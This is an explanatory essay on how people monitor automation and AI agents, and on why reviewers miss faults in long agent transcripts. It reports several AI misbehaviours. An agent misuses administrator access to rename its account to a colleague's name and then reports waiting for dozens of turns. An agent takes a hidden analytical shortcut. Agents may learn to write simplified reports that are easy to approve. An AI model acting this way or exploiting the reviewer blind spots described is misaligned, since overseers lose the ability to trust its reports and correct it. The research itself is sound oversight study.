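Salience is how much the place stands out, effort is how much work it takes to get there, expectancy is how likely the person thinks they are to find something new, and value is how much the information matters to the task. Our programmer, for example, would rarely check a test log that she has to open separately. The log matters a great deal, but it doesn't stand out, takes several clicks to reach, and has never contained a surprise. Learned carelessness would appear here as a fall in expectancy. Wickens reports that computational modeling of complacency accurately predicted how much worse people did when the automation failed in the robotic arm experiment. That supports an explanation based on attention,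 at least for a task where people had to watch a moving machine.

*Evidence accumulation* models deal with a later stage, when a person decides whether to agree with the advice. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain them in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*. Each possible answer collects evidence at its own rate, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold. An aid can affect this in two ways. It can speed up the answer that it recommends, which they call *excitation*, or slow down the competing answer, which they call *inhibition*. If v is the rate at which an answer would collect evidence without an aid, the rates with an aid are:

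- recommended answer: v + excitation
- competing answer: v − inhibition

Suppose an air traffic controller has to decide whether two aircraft are on course to come too close. They are not. Evidence for "safe" builds up at 3 units a second and evidence for "conflict" at 2, and either answer needs 6 units. Without an aid, "safe" wins after two seconds. Now an aid wrongly reports a conflict. If excitation adds 2 to the rate for "conflict", that answer wins after 1.5 seconds. If inhibition instead takes 1.5 away from the rate for "safe", "conflict" still wins, but only after three seconds. The controller makes the same commission error in both cases, and the response times help to show how it came about. (In the full model, the rates and starting points also vary at random, so the better-supported answer doesn't always win.)

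*Automated decision aids* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants did a task of this kind with aids that were right either 75% or 95% of the time. They made more errors when the aid was wrong than they did without an aid, and they took longer than usual when they answered correctly despite wrong advice. They mostly treated the less reliable aid's advice as something to consider, but the more reliable aid's advice counted directly as evidence for an answer, which is excitation. Strickland and colleagues similarly summarize the wider pattern, saying that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are and start to show excitation when it is better.

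These results fit the integrated model in that a more reliable system had more influence, but they don't establish that people paid less attention to the aircraft. In the version that Strickland and colleagues describe, the calculation takes the rate from trials without an aid and attributes any change to the advice. If people with an aid simply looked at the aircraft less, some of that might show up as excitation or inhibition. Recording where they looked would help separate this from the effect of the advice. The task also consisted of quick choices between two answers, which is very different from spending an afternoon reading an agent's transcript.

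Confidence in one's own ability could matter as well. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* describes a theory by Gao and Lee in which people's reliance on automation depends on how well they think it performs and how well they think they would do by hand. On this theory, a reviewer could start relying on an agent more without trusting it more if she lost confidence in her own ability to judge its work. That could easily happen if the agent's work became harder to follow.

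### Trust and personality

The evidence that people who trust a system more will check it less is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in a 2000 study by Skitka and others, people who believed that computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to make commission errors. Earlier work by the same group had found that such beliefs strongly predicted who would follow a computer against contrary information. Skitka's group explained the difference by how easy the information was to get. Beliefs about computers make a big difference when the information is in front of people, but vigilance and effort matter more when they have to look for it. Wickens also notes that trust in automation often correlates only weakly with actual dependence on it.

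In *Automated decision aids*, by contrast, participants who trusted the aid more also tended to count its advice directly as evidence. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people with more trust monitored less effectively. These correlations don't show that trust caused the behavior. People may also come to trust a system because they rely on it and nothing seems to go wrong, as in learned carelessness.

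The questionnaire sensibly distinguishes complacency potential from trust, since a reviewer may distrust an agent and still check very little because she is busy or bored. But even a reliable questionnaire measures what people report about themselves, which differs from what they do at the end of the week with 200 steps left to read.

Experience doesn't have a consistent effect either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. But in the 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. It would be premature to choose reviewers by personality, or to assume that a senior reviewer needs less protection against either failure.

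## How can one tell a reviewer who did not look from one who looked and still accepted?

The engineer who approved the agent's repair and the doctor who agreed with the wrong verdict each ended with a click that looks the same in a database. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what each person looked at and how much of it they took in. They also need some idea of how much checking would have been enough, because a missed fault doesn't by itself prove that someone checked too little.

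### When is rare checking a failure?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling behavior complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal, when the failure "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An operator who must watch ten displays but can read only one a minute will miss most faults that show for only a minute, however conscientious he is.

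Checking also takes time, and a reliable system may not be worth checking closely. Suppose that a step in an agent's transcript takes one minute to read, and that a harmful step takes ten hours (600 minutes) to put right if nobody catches it. If one step in 500 is harmful, reading a step saves 600 ÷ 500 = 1.2 minutes on average, so reading is just worth the time. If one step in 1,000 is harmful, reading a step saves only 0.6 minutes, and a sensible person would skip it. Two reviewers could therefore skip the same steps and miss the same kind of fault, but only the one with the less reliable agent would have been wrong to skip them.

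People who investigate accidents rarely make this comparison. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance, which reports the figure, warns that it depends on how consistently people applied the label. In May 2015, a team near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back from a job along a line that was still open to trains. They had done the same thing earlier that day without trouble, and after the near miss they all agreed that they had been complacent. They were probably right, because one safe walk was very weak evidence about the danger, and that would have been just as true if no train had come.

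Moray proposed *normative sampling*, in which the researcher works out how much checking an ideal operator would do and compares real operators with that standard. Moray and Inagaki called the ideal behavior *eutactic*, roughly "well ordered". Even an operator who checks this much can miss a fault through bad luck, so the researcher calls operators complacent only if they check less than the ideal, whether or not anything goes wrong.

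The necessary numbers are hard to estimate. In the transcript example, the right answer changed when the rate of harmful steps went from one in 500 to one in 1,000. Few people supervising an AI agent could say which rate is closer to the truth, and a new version of the agent might have a different rate. The answer can also depend on whose estimate is used. If a reviewer has seen 300 harmless steps in a row, skipping the next one may be reasonable given what she knows but still a mistake given the real rate.

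Surfing Complexity's blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* points out that engineers could not read all the output of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, even if they worked all 168 hours of the week. Any realistic standard for whether a reviewer looked therefore has to specify which parts of the record deserve attention, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance summarizes, would rather drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they decided to tolerate it. The distinction is useful because someone who skips a step after weighing the risk needs a different conversation from someone who never thought about it. But what a person was thinking is harder to establish than what they looked at.

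### Recording what people opened

The AutoCAMS experiments avoid some of these problems. Readings in the simulated space capsule stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the computer can log every reading the operator opened before accepting a diagnosis. Because each fault has known symptoms, the experimenters could list the readings needed to confirm or reject a diagnosis and score each participant by the share of these they opened, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the hardest faults, Manzey and colleagues also counted two test adjustments to the system, which distinguish diagnoses that otherwise look alike.

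This standard is stricter than Moray's because it ignores the time and attention that checking takes from other tasks. A student with two side tasks might have had good reasons to skip a reading. But the experimenters had told all the students that the aid could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses, so a student who skipped readings was at least ignoring the instructions.

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 74% of the 23 participants who finished followed a wrong diagnosis near the end of the session. Of those who followed it, 80% had opened only some of the necessary readings, or none. The other 20% had opened all of them and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

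The log also covers the first nine faults, when the aid's diagnoses were still correct. On average, people who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings for these faults, while those who later caught it opened 89%. This difference in checking is much better evidence of complacency than the error alone, because it existed before anyone had made a mistake.

In the first of Manzey and colleagues' two 2012 experiments, 18 (43%) of the 42 engineering students who worked with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis. Only seven of the 18 had not opened a necessary reading, while the other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Overall, the students who made the error had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who didn't.

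Judged by the log, these students checked carefully. While the aid was working, they opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this did not fall as the session went on. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly needed, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as the students learning to check more efficiently. This supports Moray's point. Someone who only counted clicks would have seen the students checking less and less, and might have concluded that they were becoming complacent.

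There were still some signs that effort mattered. The students opened 97.6% of what they needed for the simplest faults, but completed only 91.1% of the check for the hardest. On those hard faults, students with the most automated version of the aid skipped the most of the check, mainly by leaving out the test adjustments. These differences are small, though, and can't account for the 11 people who had done the whole check.

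### Looking without taking in

Some students opened a reading that contradicted the aid's diagnosis and still accepted the diagnosis. The log suggests that they did not notice the contradiction, rather than that they noticed it and trusted the aid more. While the aid was right, these students spent as long on each reading as the others did. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, the students who caught the error spent more time on each reading, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

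Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had carried out the checks without paying attention to what they saw. A person who notices a conflict and sides with the aid would probably hesitate a little, but this is only a guess. Someone with a lot of faith in the aid might dismiss an odd number immediately.

Their second experiment, first reported in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010), tried to settle this by questioning the participants. Eighty-eight students worked with the most automated version of the aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. The experimenters used the answers to distinguish students who had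 noticed the contradiction from those who had only had it on their screens.

Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, and nine of them had never seen it get one wrong before. Six of the 11 had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal when it had been much too low. The fourth had opened two readings but could not recall the critical relation between them. The fifth student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason for doing so.

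| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had checked in part or not at all | Of these, had checked fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it with *inattentional blindness*, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The other students' recall seems to support this interpretation, since only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

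That comparison is less convincing than it looks. A student who has just spotted a nitrogen flow that doesn't fit is likely to remember it. The questions came moments after the decision, so a student who had seen the low flow and dismissed it might have misremembered it when asked. Four people are too few to rule this out.

The three students who reported a normal flow gave the value that would have made the aid's diagnosis correct. They may have inferred the reading afterward, or the diagnosis may have led them to expect a normal flow and read the number as normal. In the second case, the aid would have biased what they saw as well as what they decided, and more attention might not have fully prevented the error. The same two explanations could apply to the airline pilots in the 1998 study who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

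Studies other than those using AutoCAMS also provide evidence that people can look at information without taking it in. In 1997 Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman placed an automated task directly on top of a manual one, so that anyone doing the manual task had the automated one in view. People still failed to monitor the automated task properly. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which some pilots looked at the indicator showing the flight management system's current mode and then made errors about the mode.

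Most real work has no hidden readings to click on, so researchers outside AutoCAMS often use eye trackers to find out where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers whose aid failed to point out a conflict between aircraft, and linked missed conflicts to fewer looks at the radar display. Such data are good evidence of not looking, but they can't show whether someone who looked took anything in. An eye tracker would have recorded Duley's participants and Sarter's pilots as looking.

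### Three routes to the same error

A person can therefore follow a wrong recommendation in at least three ways:

- **Not looking.** They never open some or all of the evidence that would expose the error. A log of clicks or eye movements can show this.
- **Looking without taking in.** The evidence is in front of them, but they don't register what it means. They tend to spend no longer on it than usual, and can't report it correctly when asked straight away.
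- **Discounting.** They know that the evidence conflicts with the recommendation and follow the recommendation anyway. They can describe the conflict, though perhaps not why they ignored it.

Not looking at the evidence is complacency, even when it leads to a commission error. Discounting the evidence is automation bias in the strict sense. Looking at the evidence without taking it in falls between the two, since the reviewer has done all the visible checking but without enough attention. This probably matters most when choosing a remedy, because a rule requiring reviewers to open the evidence wouldn't help those who already opened it.

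Some definitions of automation bias leave out people who looked and still accepted. Slides from a National Academies event describe it as following the automation's directions without looking at the data behind them. That fits the seven students in the first AutoCAMS experiment who had skipped a reading, but not the 11 who had skipped none.

Outright discounting was rare in AutoCAMS, with only one clear case among the 11 errors in the second experiment, but it is likely to be more common where the evidence is ambiguous. The AutoCAMS readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them, so anyone who noticed the conflict had little reason to doubt that the diagnosis was wrong. Rosbach's pathology experts, who sometimes gave up their own estimates for the AI's, had much more reason to think that the AI might be right.

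Outside the laboratory, it can be impossible to tell whether someone did not look or looked and still accepted the output, as with the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* and his lookouts' reports.

People can fail to look for reasons that have little to do with how much they trust the machine. Gawron reproduces an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that people reported to NASA's reporting system between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task, ahead of overreliance on automation. People chose to report these incidents, though, and pilots may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being too trusting. Gawron's example of distraction is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and didn't notice that the plane was descending.

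### People who could not have caught it

The tests above can mislead when the reviewer couldn't have recognized the fault. A reviewer who has never worked with databases can report exactly what was in a dangerous change she approved. By those tests, she might seem to have noticed the danger and discounted it, when she never knew it was there.

The evidence can also be missing. Jones and Endsley had separate categories for incidents where the necessary data were unavailable and incidents where the data were hard to make out. Similarly, if an agent's transcript records that it edited a file but omits the edit, even a careful reviewer can't tell from the transcript what changed.

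One way to identify this problem is to give the same case to similar people without the recommendation. When Manzey and colleagues did so, 1 of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the fault (7%), compared with 18 of the 42 with one (43%). The fault was therefore well within the students' abilities, and the aid caused most of the errors, though the 7% is rough because the group was small. By contrast, among the airline crews with contradictory signs of an engine fire, a quarter of those with only a paper checklist made the same error as crews with an automated aid.

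The same test would work for the doctor. If other doctors grade the answer without seeing the AI's verdict and most of them spot the wrong dose, the verdict probably swayed him. If most of them miss it too, the verdict is a minor part of the problem, and he may need a reference book or a pharmacist more than protection from automation bias.

This test is harder to run on someone who reviews an agent, because the job doesn't exist without the agent's work. One could instead show the deletion at step 143 to similar engineers and ask whether it is acceptable. If they all object immediately, the fault was recognizable, and the question becomes why the reviewer never got to it or never took it in.

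### Splitting up the chance of catching a fault

It helps to put the stages together in a simple formula:

P(catch) = inspection × noticing × rejection

Inspection is the chance that the reviewer looks at the faulty part. Noticing is the chance that a reviewer who looks there sees the fault, and rejection is the chance that a reviewer who sees the fault acts on it. These stages are a way to classify errors, not a theory of how people think. Each of the three routes to an error is a failure at one stage.

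In one invented case, an engineer reviews a long transcript and has a 30% chance of reading the step with the fault. If she reads it, she has an 80% chance of noticing the fault, and if she notices it, a 90% chance of rejecting the work. In a second invented case, a doctor reviews a short answer and almost always reads the important part. He also has an 80% chance of noticing a fault he reads, but when he notices one and the AI's verdict contradicts his own, he sticks to his view only half the time.

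| Case | Inspection | Noticing | Rejection | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Transcript, inspection doubled | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Rated answer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Rated answer, rejection raised | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Getting the engineer to read twice as much doubles her chance of catching the fault. Making her more willing to reject bad work would help very little, since even a perfect rejection rate would raise her chance only to 0.24. The doctor would gain more from standing by his own judgment. Doing so 90% of the time would raise his chance from 0.38 to 0.68, while reading every answer in full would raise it only to 0.40.

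We can estimate the rates in the AutoCAMS experiments by assuming that everyone who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 82 of the 88 students would then have inspected everything (0.93). Of those, 78 noticed the contradiction (0.95), and 77 of the 78 rejected the diagnosis (0.99). The product is 0.875, the share of all 88 students who caught the wrong diagnosis. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the same assumption gives about 0.41 for inspection and 0.64 for noticing and rejection combined. The two experiments used versions of the same simulation and the same kind of aid, but inspection was a serious weakness only in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. Guessing the weak stage from the type of task alone would therefore be risky.

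A reviewer may be unable to check properly at any stage. If the record leaves out the evidence, she can't inspect it, however willing she is. If she doesn't know enough to recognize the fault, she will seldom notice it. And if she sees something odd but can't tell whether it is wrong, she may defer to the system instead of rejecting the output. A low rate of inspection, noticing or rejection shows where the review failed, but one still needs something like the unaided comparison to find out whether the reviewer was inattentive, biased or unable to check.

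The formula also assumes that a fault is caught only if it passes through all three stages. It would not fit an engineer who might discover that something is broken by rerunning the tests, without ever reading step 143, or a rater who might reject a bad answer for the wrong reason.

A bigger problem is that changing one rate can change the others. In the table, inspection doubles and noticing stays at 0.80. But if the engineer covers twice as many steps by skimming them, noticing might fall to 0.40, and her chance of a catch would be 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.22, the same as before. If we measured only how much of the transcript she opened, we would wrongly conclude that her review had greatly improved.

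The rejection rate can also mislead, because the formula counts only cases where something is wrong. The doctor could raise his rate by becoming suspicious of every verdict, but he would then also overrule many that were right. Anyone who measures how often reviewers reject bad work therefore needs to also measure how often they reject good work.

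## Which failure dominates when a person follows a long agent transcript?

Complacency is probably the bigger danger when a person follows a long transcript, because the transcript contains far more than most people will read closely. Researchers have found that people rarely watch agents closely while the agents work, and that they miss many errors when they check a finished run. The explanation that they miss these errors because they check too little is mostly an inference from research on older automation, and some of the misses look more like automation bias.

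### Watching live and reading afterwards

A person can follow a transcript live, as the agent works, or read it after the agent has finished. A live supervisor can stop the agent before a mistake does any damage, but has to keep up with the agent and doesn't know how the task will turn out. A later reader can take as long as they like, go back to earlier steps and start from the result, but is too late to prevent any damage.

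*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended 22 minutes later.

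A supervisor who saw the renaming live could have stopped the agent and restored the name. One who checked a few minutes later would have seen only an agent waiting for an answer, which is not unusual. Someone reading the transcript afterwards would know that the agent had never got the code, and could work backward through dozens of similar messages to find out why. If the agent had finished the task anyway, that reader might have had no reason to look for the cause.

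Both jobs resemble supervisory control and share the conditions that encouraged complacency in older experiments. Serious faults are rare with a good agent. The record is long, nothing in it marks the bad step, and the person often has other agents or tasks to look after.

The bad step may also be a long way from the point where anything looks wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents worked together. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. An attentive reader could therefore have caught many of these faults, but only by paying attention well before there was any obvious trouble. (An AI model, Claude, did the annotating, so the percentages are rough.)

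The biggest difference between live supervisors and later readers may be how much other work they have at the time. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulator study, people caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task. A live supervisor is likely to have other work, especially if the agent runs for half an hour. Someone who sets aside an hour to read a transcript is closer to the people who only had gauges to watch, although a transcript is much harder to read than a gauge.

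### Long watches and rare faults

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch, even when they have nothing else to do. This decline is called the *vigilance decrement*. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

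The *low-prevalence effect* depends less on time. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage scans for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many empty scans, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target.

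A live supervisor could suffer from both effects. Someone reading afterwards can take a break whenever their attention drifts, so the vigilance decrement may be less of a problem for them. But faults are just as rare for this reader, who may well give up on a transcript too early after finding nothing in the previous 50. All this is extrapolated from watching dials and searching images, which are quite different from following an agent's reasoning.

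An experiment with a coding agent gives limited evidence of how quickly alertness can fade. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and had them check the agent's finished code rather than a transcript. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%).

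People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This would fit the idea that a failure makes people more careful and a single success undoes that. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall people caught about 40% of the hidden defects whether these came before or after the visible failure. The agent's code was also wrong in two thirds of the tasks, so this did not test how well people catch rare faults.

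### The cost of reading every step

The *TRAIL* dataset (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how long a thorough reading takes. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging annotated 148 transcripts. They checked every call to a model or a tool and recorded the location, type and seriousness of each error. This took an average of 30 minutes for a transcript of an agent looking up information and 40 minutes for one of an agent fixing software. Four rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes.

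The software transcripts contained about 33 calls on average, so the first annotation took a little over a minute per call. At that rate, the engineer's 200-step transcript would take about four hours. A reviewer who only has to decide whether to approve the work can go faster than someone who has to label every error. But the annotators didn't check anything outside the transcript, such as whether a web page contained what the agent reported.

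*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the other dataset, Who&When, which contains 184 records of failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts split the records equally and looked in each one for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Each expert later checked another's labels. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the job, or about 27 minutes per record.

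Unlike an ordinary reviewer, these experts knew that every run had failed. They were still uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they disagreed about some of these cases until they discussed them. So some of the faults that ordinary reviewers miss are probably too hard for them to recognize, even if they read every step carefully.

TRAIL reports better agreement, but its figures may overstate how well reviewers agree. Later reviewers changed the labels of only 5.3% and 5.6% of the calls they checked in the two kinds of transcript, which Deshpande and colleagues regard as high agreement. But a reviewer who starts from someone else's labels may simply go along with them. It is also easy to agree about calls without errors, and only 29% of all calls contained one. If every change concerned a call with an error, the reviewers would have revised almost a fifth of those calls.

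The time it takes to read a transcript matters for Moray's question of how much checking is enough. If reading one properly takes 30 minutes and one in 200 contains a serious fault, a person who reads them all will spend an average of 100 hours for each faulty transcript. An engineer who reads only some of them, or only the riskier steps, may therefore be checking as much as she should.

The case for skipping is much weaker when faults are common. The TRAIL transcripts averaged 5.7 errors each. Many were minor, and the researchers had given the software agent awkward instructions to produce more errors. Still, anyone who skimmed these transcripts, assuming they were probably fine, would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

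### What people catch when they check a transcript

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people overseeing an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the pages it visits.

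In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six of them, the agent estimated the child price after failing to find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

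Some of this looks like complacency. Four participants concentrated on the final answer rather than the transcript, and eight said they would want to leave the agent running while they did something else. But participants also showed signs of automation bias. One believed the transcript's report that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

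In the second study, people reviewed finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct. Each person tried three ways of presenting the run. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Average times ranged from six and a half to almost nine minutes per answer. The three versions came with different tasks, so the presentation may not explain the differences in results. Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They had paid some attention to what the agent did, but because its plan was sensible, they believed it had also carried the plan out correctly.

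The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with the standard transcript and four with a redesigned interface that had a checklist linked to the relevant steps. They could use the browser freely, and the researchers asked them to take about five minutes per answer. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

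| | Standard transcript | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The redesign made them somewhat faster at catching errors, but it also made them more confident when they had missed one.

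This is a poor result for people who had only one task, knew that the answers might be wrong and could look things up. Competing tasks can't explain it, and neither can the low-prevalence effect, because half of the answers were wrong. The time limit and selective attention may both have contributed. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In the integrated model, that is a lapse of attention and therefore partly complacency. But an answer on the screen also works as a recommendation, so accepting it too easily is automation bias as well. The accuracy figures alone can't separate the two, because they don't show whether the people who missed an error had looked at the step that contained it.

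### How developers and scientists monitor agents

Outside the laboratory, few people seem to watch an agent closely while it works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly glanced at it. Some relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long.

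Calling all of this complacency would be unfair. The developers often broke their work into small pieces, so runs were short and they could inspect the result at the end. Some also found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work well, and that it was better to stop it and start again with new instructions. Watching closely is less valuable if a person can do little with what they see. But people now give agents longer tasks, which makes relying on a quick look at the end riskier.

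The developers put more effort into reviewing the work afterwards, though they mainly checked the code and test results rather than the transcript. Five of them treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. This saves a lot of reading, but it misleads the reviewer when the agent departs from its plan. The reviewer has then relied on the agent's account instead of the evidence, which is closer to automation bias than to a failure to look.

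*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine analyses. The staff run the agents on set tasks and examine the results and records afterwards instead of watching continuously.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the range the laboratory counted as correct. The staff discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Anyone who had checked only the result would have approved it and had a little more reason to trust the agent, which is how learned carelessness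 starts.

The laboratory's lead researcher also showed Passi and Singh a quicker check. In a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A glance at the plot can replace a good deal of reading, but it doesn't reveal every fault. For example, the programming language Python starts counting from zero and MATLAB starts from one, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this when it moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The plot still looks plausible, so a person could examine it carefully and see nothing wrong. The weak stage in this case would be noticing rather than inspection.

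Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and their laboratory would be a poor place to look for it. The staff's job was to find out where agents fail, so they had much more reason to read the record than someone who just wants the work done. Even so, the amount of reading can be discouraging. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

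### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest set of data on live oversight, drawn from people's use of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%.

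Users can also interrupt Claude during a turn, which is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops. New users did this in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

The rise in auto-approval is consistent with learned carelessness. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users switch from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this explanation, because a person who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

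However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they seem. A user who approves each action can correct Claude at the approval request without interrupting. Once that user turns on auto-approval, interrupting becomes the main way to correct Claude during a turn. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the user corrected Claude less often overall. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. And people who complete 750 sessions may already have been different at the start from those who stopped after 20.

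Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. According to Claude's own classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. The figures don't show how many faults the users let through. An experienced user interrupts about 90 times in 1,000 turns. If 20 of those 1,000 turns contain a serious fault, the user might have interrupted all 20 or none.

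Both explanations could be true of the same person. Someone may step in quickly when an agent hangs or keeps repeating the same steps, but still miss a step that quietly turns off the backups. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily identified faulty code when the tests failed but missed most of the defects that caused no visible trouble. A person who interrupts an agent often could therefore still be very complacent about faults that are not obvious.

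The growth of auto-approval also isn't enough to show complacency, since less checking can be the right response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We can't call that drop complacent without knowing how many interventions the remaining faults warranted. Anthropic found that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience, but it is still unknown whether they give them too much.

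The same figures would also mean something different today. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (first published August 2026) that an automated check would soon replace manual approval of each action as the default for users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A new user who never approves an action by hand may now just be using the default settings.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

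So far, complacency has meant that a capable person checks too little. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue, more pessimistically, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

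Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. When an agent does most of the work, the person supervising it gets less practice and understands less of what is going on. The agent also produces more material than the person can follow and keeps making routine requests, so the person gets tired and approves things without thinking. If developers then treat these approvals as a sign of good work and train later agents on them, those agents may learn to produce confident, simplified reports that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

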